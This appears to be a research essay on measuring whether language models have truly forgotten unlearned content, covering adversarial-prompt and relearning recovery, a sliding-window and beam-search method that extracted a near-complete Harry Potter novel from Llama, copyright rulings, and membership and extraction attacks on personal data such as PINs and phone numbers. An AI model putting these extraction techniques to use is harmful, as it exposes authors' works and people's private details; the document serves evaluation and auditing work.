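Some evidence also comes from real knowledge. Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) reports on a study by Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap, done in a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic. They examined 23 public models that had undergone unlearning of cyberattack knowledge and whose accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions had dropped towards chance. When they compared the probabilities the models gave to the answer texts, 14 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the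 questions the original model had got right. Models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO or SimNPO seemed to compute the answer in their middle layers and suppress it near the final layer. The study did not test whether any of the models could help someone carry out an attack.

### How the choice of scores changes the winner

Developers also use these scores to choose an unlearning method, and which method ranks best depends heavily on which scores they include. Dorna and colleagues ranked eight methods by forgetting, membership and general usefulness. SimNPO came first, and GradDiff came last with an overall score of 0.009. When they left out membership, GradDiff came first with 0.87.

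GradDiff had a forgetting score of 0.97, while the retrained model, which was never trained on the authors, scored only 0.31. A ranking that rewards forgetting without limit therefore places GradDiff above the retrained model. SimNPO scored 0.32, close to the retrained model.

Scores also depend on each method's settings. NPO's membership score was 0.06 in this ranking but 0.875 in Lee, Kim and Jo's, on the same benchmark and a model of the same size. This is probably mainly because Dorna and colleagues tuned each method only on forgetting and usefulness, while Lee, Kim and Jo also considered membership when choosing configurations. Dorna and colleagues left membership out because a real developer would rarely have the retrained model or comparable unseen text it requires.

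### Recovery by changing the prompt

Some unlearned content can be recovered without changing the model's weights. *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, November 2026) presented a study of this by Microsoft Research and the University of Massachusetts Amherst. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reported that the researchers recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests.

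*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) applied six unlearning methods to a 3-billion-parameter Llama model finetuned on TOFU. Two of the methods work through the prompt, and their Forget Quality fell almost to zero as the forget set grew, so there was little successful forgetting to attack. The paper tested the other four, NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO, with adversarial prompts written to draw out the forgotten answers. A model judge then scored whether each of 1,280 responses gave the correct fact.

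The 84.3% is the success rate against the least resistant of the four methods, and the rate against the most resistant was 72.8%. *AI 遺忘機制破功 微軟研究揭對抗提示洩漏率逾七成* (何, 2026) gives a rate of 87.5% for the model before unlearning, so unlearning lowered the rate under these prompts by only 3.2 to 14.7 percentage points. These rates are shares of attempts, so if the researchers tried several prompts per question, the share of facts that at least one prompt recovered could be higher.

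A retrained model's success rate under the same prompts would show how many of the successes were guesses. Guessing is unlikely to explain most of them, since the retrained model in the leak@k study answered only 8.3% of TOFU questions correctly under greedy decoding. However, that model was smaller and was evaluated with a different scorer, and an adversarial prompt can narrow down the possible answers.

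The judge's scores correlated strongly with ROUGE-L (0.924), and only 27 responses scored high with the judge but low on ROUGE-L. ROUGE would therefore have caught most of these leaks if the ordinary test had used these prompts, so in this experiment the choice of prompts mattered more than the choice of scorer.

The success rate also depended on the kind of prompt. It averaged 86.6% for the most effective kind and was between 45% and 70% for multiple-choice questions. In seven languages other than English, only 33 of 1,116 attempts succeeded. A tester who used only those languages would have wrongly concluded that the facts were gone. The model had learned the invented facts in English and may never have been able to state them in another language.

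### The cost of bringing content back

Greedy, probability and membership tests all measure the model in its current state. None of them directly measures how much further training it would take to bring the content back. Suppose two unlearned models each answer 10% of the questions about the content they were meant to forget. With further training, one returns to 80% after 20 updates, while the other needs 400, as many as a retrained model. All three tests could give these models the same scores, even though the first still relearns the content faster than a retrained model would.

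In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) reversed the effects of unlearning with a small dataset, even one only loosely related to the forgotten text. Deeb and Roger recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that models had before unlearning.

Relearning tests can also mislead. *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that some tests add substantial new information to the model and that results vary a good deal between tasks. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) recommends reporting results from training on part of the forget set separately from results from training on unrelated data. Recovery after training on unrelated data is better evidence that the model still held the content.

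Prompting is a poor substitute for finetuning as a test of what a model still holds. Feng and colleagues cite work by Che and others suggesting that finetuning attacks usually recover at least as much knowledge as adversarial prompts do. A model that withstands further training will therefore probably withstand prompting, but one that withstands prompting may still recover the knowledge with further training.

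Lee, Kim and Jo propose using the depth score instead of repeating quantisation and relearning tests on every model, because neither quantisation nor relearning changes the score much. But a stable score may not predict the results of those tests. In their experiments, one epoch of relearning quickly restored the models' generated answers while the depth score hardly moved. To justify replacing a relearning test with the score, they would have to show that models with higher depth scores take longer to relearn.

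## Choosing a metric for copyright

An author whose novel was in a model's training data could accuse the developer of copying the book to train the model, of distributing a model that contains a copy, or of running a service that outputs parts of the book. Dozens of US lawsuits make one or more of these claims, according to *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, and each claim needs different evidence.

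US courts can award up to $150,000 in statutory damages for each infringed work, and they could order a developer to destroy an infringing model, as they have done with bootleg DVDs. Unlearning the book would probably cost the developer far less, but the developer would need evidence to convince the court that it had worked.

### What each claim requires

Copyright protects the expression in a work, not its facts or ideas, so a copyright test should mainly measure whether the model reproduces the work's wording. The Who's Harry Potter model described earlier had mostly stopped reproducing the novels but could still answer questions about them. In a copyright case, that is a much smaller problem than if it could still reproduce the novels but not answer questions about them. Removing the exact wording isn't a complete defence, though, because copyright can also protect distinctive characters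 and detailed plots.

A copyright claim about outputs depends on how likely the model is to produce a recognisable copy in ordinary use. A tester can measure this by computing the passage's probability at the service's own settings, or by sampling if the service returns only text. A claim that the model contains a copy depends on whether the passage is in the weights, so the tester can prompt the model with long stretches of the book and use whatever decoding scheme extracts the text. A claim about training depends on whether the developer used the book at all, which membership tests are meant to detect.

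### Measuring one book at a time

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* measures how much of a particular book a model has memorised by moving a window through the entire text. The researchers applied this method to 14 open models and 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers used for training. They picked 100 of the books at random and the rest by hand, including some by authors who were suing Meta.

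1. The tester takes 100 tokens from the start of the book. The first 50 are the prompt and the other 50 are the text to extract.
2. A single teacher-forced pass gives the probability that top-k sampling, with k = 40 and a temperature of 1, would produce those 50 tokens exactly.
3. The window moves forward by ten characters, and the tester repeats the calculation until the end of the book. *The Great Gatsby* yields about 27,000 overlapping passages.
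4. A passage counts as extractable if its probability is at least 0.1%, or one in a thousand attempts.
5. The book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall within at least one extractable 50-token continuation.

The windows overlap because outsiders rarely know how a developer split the text for training, and a passage may be easy to extract from one starting point but not from another. Each character falls within roughly twenty continuations, and the method counts it if any of them is extractable. The method therefore searches for the places where memorisation is strongest.

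This also makes it a good test for unlearned models, although the researchers did not use it on any. Suppose unlearning has left every token on a page with a probability of 0.98, except for one that now has 0.0001. Greedy decoding from the top of the page departs from the text at that token, and any continuation that includes it has a probability of about 0.004%, well below the threshold. But continuations that end before the token or start after it have a probability of 36%, so nearly all of the page still counts as extractable. A developer could reduce the coverage substantially only by suppressing tokens throughout the book.

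A sequence of 50 tokens reaches the 0.1% threshold only if the tokens' probabilities average about 87%. To check that a model could not reach it by chance, the researchers ran the same procedure on text that the models had not been trained on. They first tested Phi 4, which Microsoft did not train on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Only four small areas of the book were extractable, and these contained famous quotations, including passages from the King James Bible and a 2004 speech by Barack Obama, that were very likely in Phi 4's training data from other sources.

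The researchers then tested Meta's Llama models on four books published in 2025, after Llama 3.1's training had ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, nothing came close to the threshold. In the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, only one of about 62,000 passages had a probability of at least 10⁻¹⁶, and only with the longer prompts. The threshold is ten trillion times higher than that, so the researchers could have set it lower, and their figures almost certainly understate how much the models have memorised.

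These controls rule out chance, but they don't show that the extractable text belongs to the author. A claimant who relies on coverage should first remove quotations, copyright notices and other text the author didn't write.

### Why an average misses the question

Copyright claims concern specific works, but developers and researchers usually report an average over random passages from a collection. For Llama 3.1 70B and Books3, the average extraction rate is about 0.6%. If the books were all the same length, the model could have memorised 0.6% of every book, or all of 1,200 books and nothing from the rest. Most authors would have little basis for a claim in the first case, but 1,200 would have a strong one in the second.

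The real distribution is very uneven. Coverage is below 2% for most of the 200 books, but Llama 3.1 70B has memorised almost all of *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The table compares the Harry Potter book with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. The second column gives the number of attempts needed for a 90% chance of producing a passage that only just meets the threshold.

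| Minimum probability of a passage | Attempts | *Harry Potter*, Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter*, Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter*, Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim*, Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 43.3% | 4.4% | 0.08% | 0.12% |
| 10% | 22 | 75.4% | 15.0% | 0.10% | 0.28% |
| 1% | 230 | 90.9% | 25.5% | 0.40% | 0.38% |

Developers trained all three models on Books3, which includes both novels. Proof that a model was trained on a book is therefore very weak evidence that the model can reproduce it. Model size doesn't reliably predict how much of a particular book a model can reproduce either. At the 50% threshold, Pythia 12B has higher coverage of *Sandman Slim* (0.26%) than the much larger Llama 3.1 70B.

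Coverage also depends on prompt length. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* is about 12.5% with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. The longer prompts reveal text the model had already memorised, since coverage of the unseen novel stays at zero for every prompt length, apart from its copyright notice. A developer who reported only the 50-token figure would mislead a court about what the model contains.

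The researchers conclude that class actions are a poor fit for claims about memorisation, since class members need to have common issues and injuries. An average over a forget set is also a poor fit, because it can hide a single novel that unlearning left intact, and that novel's author can still sue.

### Copies with a few words changed

A copy can infringe copyright without being exact, so a test that counts only exact matches can miss infringing copies that differ by as little as a comma. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* reports that 1.42% of Wikipedia passages were extractable from OLMo 2 32B when only the exact text counted. Allowing a few edits, with the beam-search method described earlier, raised the figure to 2.57%.

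The difference for a single passage can be much larger. In some cases the exact text had a probability of zero, but close copies had a combined probability of over 85%. This can happen if one token of the original, such as an unusual punctuation mark, is not among the model's 40 most likely tokens at that point and the model usually substitutes something similar.

Unlearning could create the same pattern by replacing a word in each sentence with a synonym, so near-verbatim probability is the better measure for copyright.

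A test that allows edits should also be run on unseen text, with the same number of edits allowed. The tests on unseen books showed that models don't reach 0.1% by chance on exact text, but allowing edits makes chance matches more likely because more continuations count as a match. There is also no set number of edits at which a copy stops infringing. Courts compare the protected expression in the two works, and changing five words matters more in a short poem than on a page of prose.

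### Whether ordinary output shows what the model contains

A model can have high coverage of a book even when the book is hard to extract from it. The sliding-window test supplies the true text before each passage, so anyone using it to pirate a novel would already need half the novel. They might also need a thousand attempts for each passage and would have no way to tell which attempt was right.

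The researchers found a much easier way to reproduce *Harry Potter*. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the opening words "Mr. and Mrs. D" and had it continue with beam search, 50 tokens at a time, using its own output as the next prompt. When the model stopped at the end of a chapter, their program added the next chapter's heading. This produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. The researchers describe this as an extreme case that does not represent most of the books they tested.

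The researchers used a version of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, that only continues text. Companies that run commercial chatbots can train them to refuse requests for long quotations, or can filter their output. A company might then argue that its model no longer contains a book because users never see the text. Findings from 2026 weaken this argument. Researchers have extracted long passages of books from the models behind commercial services, and have found that finetuning a model on some authors' books can lead it to reproduce long passages by others.

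The finetuning result is the more informative of the two for unlearning. As with relearning on unrelated data, the finetuning data doesn't contain the sentences that reappear, so a model that never reproduces a book's text in ordinary use may still contain it. A developer who claims to have removed a book should finetune the unlearned model on unrelated books and repeat the test.

### What the courts have decided

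*Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) points out that until November 2025, courts paid little attention to whether a model is itself a copy. Then an English court and a German court gave opposite answers within a week of each other.

In the German case, GEMA, a society that manages songwriters' rights, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had used the lyrics for training, according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, so GEMA did not need a membership test. Its evidence was that ChatGPT produced the lyrics when simply asked for the words of a named song. The court compared the outputs with the originals and decided that texts so long and complex could not match by coincidence.

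OpenAI argued that its models produce only probability distributions, and that the decoding step adds randomness before any text appears, as BananaIP's *When Chatbots Sing Songs AI Outputs and Copyright Liability* explains. The court rejected this defence. It held that fixing a text as probability values can count as reproducing it, according to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*, and that GEMA did not have to locate the lyrics within the model. Some outputs contained invented words, mostly at the beginning or end, but the court still found the lyrics recognisable. An exact-match test on the full lyrics would have missed those copies.

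The same court ruled for GEMA again in July 2026, this time against the music generator Suno, as n-tv's *KI-Musikfirma Suno darf bestimmte Songs nicht mehr nutzen* (2026) reported. The case concerned the music of six songs, not their lyrics. According to the court's press release, which DATEV republished, GEMA's prompts gave the original lyrics, the title and the style, but no melody, harmony or rhythm. So the prompts didn't contain the material that GEMA accused Suno of copying.

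Suno replied that the similarities came from general musical patterns and from the way the prompts narrowed the options. The court again relied on the length and complexity of the works to rule out chance. A control test would have answered Suno more directly. If the same kind of prompt, with the lyrics of a song outside the model's training data, did not produce that song's melody, the prompts could not have caused the match.

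In the Suno ruling, the Munich court also applied US law to Suno's copying in the United States. It rejected the defence of fair use, which permits some unlicensed copying, because the songs reappeared in the outputs. Two American judges had accepted fair use in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, but the Munich court said those cases differed because little or none of the training data had reached users. If other courts follow this reasoning, extraction results will matter even in disputes about training.

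The English case was about Stable Diffusion, an image generator from Stability AI. Getty Images, a photo agency, dropped its claim about training because it could not show that any training took place in the UK. It also dropped its claim about outputs, explaining that Stability had agreed to block the prompts in question (Mondaq, *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*). The High Court therefore had to decide whether the model itself was an infringing copy, and it held that the weights "do not store an infringing copy" (quoted in European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026).

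The rulings differ on what weights are, but the two courts also had different evidence. The Munich court could compare long outputs with the originals, while Getty had dropped its claim about outputs by the end of the trial. The English ruling is therefore a weak precedent for a model that demonstrably recites a book. Getty's agreement with Stability also shows that the remedy can depend on the claim, because blocking a prompt can stop a particular output but doesn't change the weights.

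*ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (Deutschlandfunk, April 2026) reported that OpenAI had appealed against the Munich judgment, saying the court had misunderstood how models work. The Suno judgment was not final when the court announced it. Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* (Pinsent Masons). Getty argues that a model can be an "infringing copy" even if nobody made an actual copy (Tobitt, 2025). If Getty wins on that point, proof that a developer trained on a work could matter more than proof that the model can reproduce it.

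The EU's highest court may settle some of these questions for Germany. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the Munich court said a pending Hungarian case, C-250/25, would clarify them. An adviser to the EU court has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot gives infringing answers, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*, but such opinions do not bind the judges.

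Lemley and Cooper report that no US court has yet decided whether a model that has memorised a work contains a copy of it. The first appellate ruling on AI training, *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, went against the developer of a legal search tool. But that tool returned existing passages rather than writing new text, and the judges expressly left generative AI for other cases (The Legal 500, *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling*, 2026). The main cases against OpenAI were still pending in November 2026.

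In July 2026, the Delhi High Court refused to grant the news agency ANI an interim order against OpenAI, according to Remfry & Sagar's *ANI v. OpenAI* (2026). Provisionally, it considered training to be covered by fair dealing, an exception similar to fair use, but held that Indian law applied even though OpenAI's servers are abroad. OpenAI appealed in November, and Mint's *OpenAI Challenges Delhi High Court Ruling On India’s Copyright Law* (2026) gives 5 December as the hearing date.

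### How easy extraction has to be

Lemley and Cooper predict that courts will take a functional approach and find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. They consider this outcome unsatisfying as policy but the most likely one under current US law. Both have an interest in the debate, since Cooper is the lead author of the books study and Lemley used to represent Meta, Anthropic and other defendants in several of the lawsuits.

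The alternative is to treat any memorised text in the weights as a copy, however hard it is to extract. The choice between these views can change which passages count as copies. The calibrated thresholds described earlier can identify a passage from a book as memorised when its probability is only 10⁻²¹. That might be enough to make it a copy under the broader view, but a passage that nobody could ever sample probably would not count under the functional view, even if a statistician were certain that the model had learned it.

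Whether extraction counts as straightforward depends on the prompt and the decoding scheme as well as the number of attempts. Someone who pastes in 800 tokens of a novel contributes much more to the extraction than someone who asks for a song by its title. A passage with a probability near 0.1% takes about a thousand samples on average, but according to the books study, beam search can often produce a near-exact copy of such a passage on the first attempt. A developer who quotes only the number of samples may therefore be exaggerating the difficulty.

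The effort needed to extract a passage could also affect who is responsible for the copy. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* argues that the case against a developer is stronger when simple prompts produce the copy. If a claimant's lawyer has to run thousands of prompts to get one infringing passage, the lawyer looks more like the one who made the copy.

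The functional view would suit developers who use unlearning, because they could turn an infringing model into a lawful one by making the text hard enough to extract, even if traces remained in the weights. But the model's legal status would then depend on the best extraction method known at the time. It is also unclear whether finetuning would count as straightforward. Anyone can finetune an open model, whereas the operator of a closed one can refuse to allow it.

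### What to measure and report

For claims about outputs and about the model itself, the most useful measurement is the probability that the model produces exact or near-exact passages from the work in dispute. A tester should report how much of the work is extractable at several thresholds, as in the table above, and how many attempts each threshold implies. The length of the longest continuous copy also matters, since 50 tokens are a tiny part of a novel but may be most of a song's refrain.

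This measurement takes a manageable amount of computing for a single lawsuit. The books study used 394 days of GPU time for more than 3,000 experiments, or about three hours each. The measurement also requires access to the model's probabilities. A claimant who can only sample from a closed service would need thousands of samples per passage to find most of the passages near the 0.1% threshold.

The tester should run the same procedure on a control text, preferably a book of the same kind that is too recent for the model to have seen. A second run with simple prompts, such as the title or the first line, would show what an ordinary user could obtain. For an unlearned model, a comparison with the original model is also useful, because a large fall in coverage shows that unlearning made a difference. Matching a retrained model matters less for copyright than for privacy, because over-suppression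 might reveal that the book was in the training data but does not reproduce any of its text.

An exact greedy match on a long, distinctive passage is enough to show that the model can reproduce it, and a judge can understand this evidence without statistics. But a model that fails the test may still be able to reproduce the passage, because the match fails if even one correct token is no longer ranked first.

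Membership tests are relevant when a developer denies having used a work, or when the dispute is about how it obtained the work. Even then, extraction can be more convincing. The membership attacks described earlier are weak on large pretrained models, but a model's ability to reproduce long, unique passages from a book is hard to explain unless it trained on them. On this basis, the books study concludes that DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemma models trained on at least parts of some of the books it tested, although their developers had not disclosed whether they used Books3. Failure to extract a book does not show that the model never trained on it. *Sandman Slim* was in Llama's training data, and the model can reproduce almost none of it.

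## Choosing a metric for privacy

A language model can harm someone's privacy by producing a detail about them, such as a phone number or a diagnosis. Extraction tests measure this risk. Even if the model never produces such a detail, its behaviour can harm them by revealing that their record was in the training data, which is the risk membership tests measure. Someone who asks a developer to delete their data may be worried about either risk.

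How much the second risk matters depends on what else is in the training data. Anyone with an online presence probably appears in a large web crawl, so finding out that a general chatbot was trained on a page about them reveals almost nothing. But if a hospital finetunes a model on letters to its HIV patients, finding out that someone's letter was in the training data reveals their diagnosis.

In the standard membership game, the attacker has the complete record to test, but someone who already has a patient's letter usually knows the diagnosis. The attack does most harm when it works with only part of the record, such as a name, an age and some appointment dates. *Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) cites a study of medical AI by Knolle and colleagues, which found that partial records were still enough to identify some people. A tester should therefore give the attack only the information a realistic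 attacker would have.

### Whether a membership signal leads to the text

In the study for which they trained over 4,000 reference models, Hayes and colleagues checked whether the texts that are easiest to identify as training data are also the easiest to extract, which would make testing simpler. They ran LiRA, which compares a text's probability under models trained with and without it, against a model with 140 million parameters. They then took the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be training data and measured how easily the model could reproduce them, using each text's first 50 tokens as the prompt and the next 50 as the text to extract.

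Of the 1,000 texts, 713 really were in the training data, compared with about 500 for a random choice. The easiest of these to extract had a probability of about 0.0067 per sample. By the formula for repeated attempts, a 90% chance of producing it takes

log(1 − 0.9) / log(1 − 0.0067) ≈ 340 samples.

The paper plots this text's negative log-probability as about 5. This is a natural logarithm, since e⁻⁵ is 0.0067. Reading it as a base-10 logarithm would give a probability of 10⁻⁵ and an estimate of 230,000 attempts, nearly 700 times too high.

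Most of the other texts had values above 100, meaning probabilities below about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Nobody will ever obtain them by sampling, although LiRA's confidence scores were higher for them than for almost any other text. As in Case B, training can make a text much more likely and still leave it too improbable to sample in practice.

Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between the two risks. This may not hold for larger models, because a small model that has seen each text once can reproduce very few of them, which leaves little variation to reveal a correlation. But the experiment does show that a strong membership signal does not imply that anyone can extract the text.

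Membership scores might still help an attacker choose among candidates the model has already generated. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, tested this with GPT-Neo 1.3B and 1,000 passages that each appeared once in its training data. For each passage, they gave the model the first 50 tokens, generated 20 possible continuations and used a score to pick one. With the best generation settings, picking the most probable continuation gave the exact text for 50.7% of the passages. Min-K% and one other membership score did slightly better, most scores did about the same, and Min-K%++ did worse.

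So an attacker who can already compute probabilities gains little from the membership scores. They can only rank text that the model has produced, and the difficult part is getting the model to produce it. (The 50.7% is no guide to ordinary training data. It is far above the extraction rates for emails reported earlier, so this benchmark's passages are probably unusually easy.)

SAFR AI's research blog post *Precise Detection and Extraction of Training Data from LLMs* is a possible counterexample. It reports using strong membership attacks to extract more than half of the training set from finetuned models. Finetuning often repeats its data, so the result is a reason to test finetuned models more carefully, but it doesn't mean that a membership signal is enough by itself.

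### Extraction as evidence of membership

Concluding that a model remembers a text because it produces it is much safer than concluding that it has forgotten the text because it doesn't. A model is very unlikely to produce a long, distinctive passage or a stranger's phone number that it has never seen.

Maricato tested this with 500 documents from the training data of the Pythia models, 300 with an email address and 200 with a phone number. The model received the text before the address or number and generated 32 samples at a temperature of 1. A document counted as leaking if any sample contained the exact identifier. Some addresses, such as a large company's support address, might appear in any context, so Maricato repeated the test with unrelated prompts and excluded every identifier that the model still produced.

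Pythia 6.9B leaked the identifiers of 83 documents (16.6%): 64 email addresses and 19 phone numbers. The smallest model in the comparison, with 410 million parameters, leaked those of 5.6%. These figures are probably too low, because even when 32 samples contain no leak, the probability of a leak could still be as high as 9% per sample, at 95% confidence.

The model can recite some people's phone numbers, but an average membership score would have missed these leaks. Maricato ran a blind classifier, which uses only the words in a document and never queries the model, on a standard set of training and unseen documents. It had an AUC of 0.646. Adding the strongest signal from sampled text raised the AUC by only 0.009, within the margin of error. An auditor who saw only that result might wrongly conclude that sampling reveals nothing about the training data.

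The blind classifier's score also shows that a membership test can score well without detecting membership. With a truly random split, the classifier should have scored about 0.5, so the two groups must differ in some other way, perhaps because the benchmark filters out unseen documents that overlap with the training data. A tester should run a blind classifier first and credit an attack only for its improvement over that classifier's score.

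The unrelated prompt can't establish Maricato's claim that each leak is attributable to one particular document, because it removes contextual clues along with the document. If the original text mentions Jane Smith and her employer, a model could use them to guess her work email address without having seen it. A model trained without the document would be a better control. Phone numbers are harder to guess, so the 19 that leaked (9.5%) are stronger evidence of memorization than the email addresses.

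A model may also have learned an identifier from several documents. Programmers often put the same contact address in many files, which may be one reason 35.8% of the identifiers leaked when the preceding text was code, compared with 12.1% when it was prose. A developer who receives a deletion request therefore has to find every copy of the address, because unlearning one page won't help much if ten others with the same address remain in the retain set.

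### Short secrets

In ordinary prose, longer passages leaked much less than identifiers. Maricato measured how much of an arbitrary continuation Pythia 2.8B could recover, and prose from the training data scored at most 1.4 percentage points higher than unseen prose. The comparison is loose because the experiments used different documents and model sizes, but a model can evidently leak a short identifier from the kind of document whose full sentences it doesn't leak.

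One reason is that a short secret has few tokens. The table compares four invented secrets. In the second and fourth rows, the unlearned model gives every digit or token of the secret a probability of 0.5.

| Secret | Probability in unlearned model | Samples for a 90% chance | Probability in retrained model | Samples for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-digit PIN | 2% | 114 | 0.01% | about 23,000 |
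| Last seven digits of a phone number | 0.8% | 294 | 10⁻⁷ | about 23 million |
| Diagnosis, one of ten common ones | 30% | 7 | 25% | 9 |
| 50-token passage from a medical letter | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | about 3 quadrillion | 10⁻²⁰ | about 2 × 10²⁰ |

The PIN and the phone number are serious leaks, because a few hundred samples are enough to reveal them, which takes minutes, while a retrained model would need far more. The diagnosis is even easier to extract, but a retrained model can predict it nearly as well, perhaps from the patient's age and medication, so unlearning has little left to remove. The letter has left a trace in the model, but nobody can recover its text by sampling.

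An attacker can often check a short secret elsewhere, as with the credit card number earlier, so the limit on these checks matters as well as the limit on queries to the model. A bank may block a card after three wrong PINs, but the attacker can first sample from the model a thousand times and then try the three most frequent answers. A PIN with a probability of 2% would appear about 20 times. If no other PIN has a probability above 0.1%, each would appear about once at most, and the attacker could be fairly sure of the PIN without checking it with the bank. Nobody can check a diagnosis this way, so the tester should check whether the true one stands out among the model's answers, and whether it does so more than in a retrained model.

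Short secrets also have few possible values, so an attacker who can see the model's probabilities doesn't have to sample. There are only 10,000 four-digit PINs, and the attacker can rank them all by probability. Suppose unlearning has reduced the true PIN's probability to 0.05%, while every other PIN has about 0.01%. Sampling would take about 4,600 attempts for a 90% chance of producing the true PIN, but it is at the top of the ranked list.

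Over-suppression is just as revealing here as it was for the earlier question with four plausible answers. If the developer lowers the true PIN's probability to one in a billion and leaves the others at one in ten thousand, the true PIN will be the least likely on the list. A membership signal can be enough to recover a short secret because, unlike the possible versions of a long passage, all its possible values can be listed and tested.

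By contrast, membership tests that do not list the candidates are weak on short records, which give them few tokens to work with. In Hayes and colleagues' experiment with the 140-million-parameter model, the texts that LiRA identified most confidently tended to be longer. A failed attack on a short record is therefore poor evidence that its secret is safe.

Changing the decoding settings offers little protection. When Maricato varied the temperature from 0.3 to 1.3 and top-p from 0.9 to 1, the amount of recovered text barely changed.

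### What European guidance asks for

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) coordinates the privacy regulators of the EU's member states. In September 2024, the Irish regulator asked it when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous and so falls outside the EU's main privacy law, the GDPR. EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) sets two conditions, both of which must hold for every person whose data the developer used for training:

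- the likelihood of someone extracting their personal data directly from the model is insignificant, and
- the likelihood of someone obtaining such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident, is insignificant.

Regulators should judge both against all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Relevant factors include cost, time, the available technology and any other information the person might have. The EDPB expects regulators to decide case by case, and to consider more kinds of attack for a public model than for one that only employees can use.

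The board gives no number for "insignificant", but the two conditions rule out some ways of testing. Since they apply to each person, an average over the forget set can't show that a model meets them. The first condition explicitly includes probabilistic extraction. The board doesn't define this term, but a developer who tested only with greedy decoding would struggle to argue that they had covered it. An output filter may help with the second condition, but it doesn't protect against direct access to the model.

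The number of attempts needed to extract a text fits this framework well. A phone number that takes 294 samples can clearly be extracted by means reasonably likely to be used, while a passage that takes three quadrillion can't, at least by sampling. Between those extremes, it depends on who can query the model, how often, and what the data is worth to them.

The opinion names several kinds of attack that developers might test against, including membership inference, regurgitation of training data and exfiltration. It also names attribute inference, in which an attacker uses the model to work out a missing detail about a person, and model inversion and reconstruction, which work backwards from the model to the data. The board warns that passing such tests is evidence only that the model resists the attacks tested.

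It is less clear whether a membership signal alone would make a model fail. The board says people may be able to infer membership from a model in realistic scenarios, but both conditions are about obtaining personal data. Membership in the hospital model's training data reveals a diagnosis, so a successful attack seems to obtain personal data. The argument is much weaker for a model trained on a general web crawl. Neither condition requires the model to match a retrained one.

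Developers have a strong reason to want their models to count as anonymous. If a developer trained a model unlawfully on personal data but then anonymised the model, the board considers that the unlawful training should not affect the model's later use. Unlearning a few people's records won't make a model anonymous, because everyone else's data has to meet the same standard.

The developer also has to document its claim that the model is anonymous. Regulators should look for reports on who tested the model, when, how and to what extent, along with the results and measures of how likely re-identification is. If a regulator can't confirm from these records that the anonymisation was effective, it can find that the developer has failed its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted personal data from the model.

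### Membership, one record at a time

A membership test also has to measure how well individuals are protected, and the usual metric, AUC, is badly suited to this. Suppose a clinic in a city of a million people has finetuned a model on its 1,000 patients' records, and someone runs two attacks on the whole population.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients identified | 50% | 2% |
| Other people wrongly identified | 10% | 0.001% |
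| Approximate AUC | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| People flagged who are patients | 500 | 20 |
| People flagged who are not | 99,900 | 10 |
| Chance that a flagged person is a patient | 0.5% | 67% |

Attack A has a much higher AUC, but its flags are very weak evidence that a person's data was used in training. Attack B looks no better than guessing, yet it exposes 20 patients with reasonable confidence. According to Maricato, Knolle and colleagues found a similar pattern in medical classifiers, where average results were near chance but a small group of people were at high risk. Testers should therefore report how many members an attack identifies at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%.

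The same reasoning applies to LiRA's 713 correct answers out of 1,000. Half of the candidates in that experiment were members. If only one person in a thousand were a patient, equally strong evidence would raise the probability that a given person was a patient from 0.1% to about 0.25%.

Individual verdicts can be unreliable even at a low false-positive rate. Hayes and colleagues trained 127 copies of a 302-million-parameter model on the same roughly 500,000 texts, changing only the random seed that sets the order of the training data. LiRA's AUC was about 0.75 every time. But at a false-positive rate of 2%, its verdicts on 18.4% of the training texts were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips, with each of those texts labelled a "member" for between 52 and 75 of the 127 copies. For about 40% of the training texts, LiRA gave the same verdict for no more than 72% of the copies.

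Training order may be part of the reason, because texts the model saw late were easier to identify. Whatever the cause, a correct verdict on such a text depends a lot on luck.

This instability matters more for judging an unlearning method than for judging a released model. An attacker has only the released model, and a patient they identify correctly has been exposed even if the guess was lucky. A developer who wants to show that a method protects people should run it on several copies of the model and report how often each record is detected, because a record may go undetected in a single run by luck.

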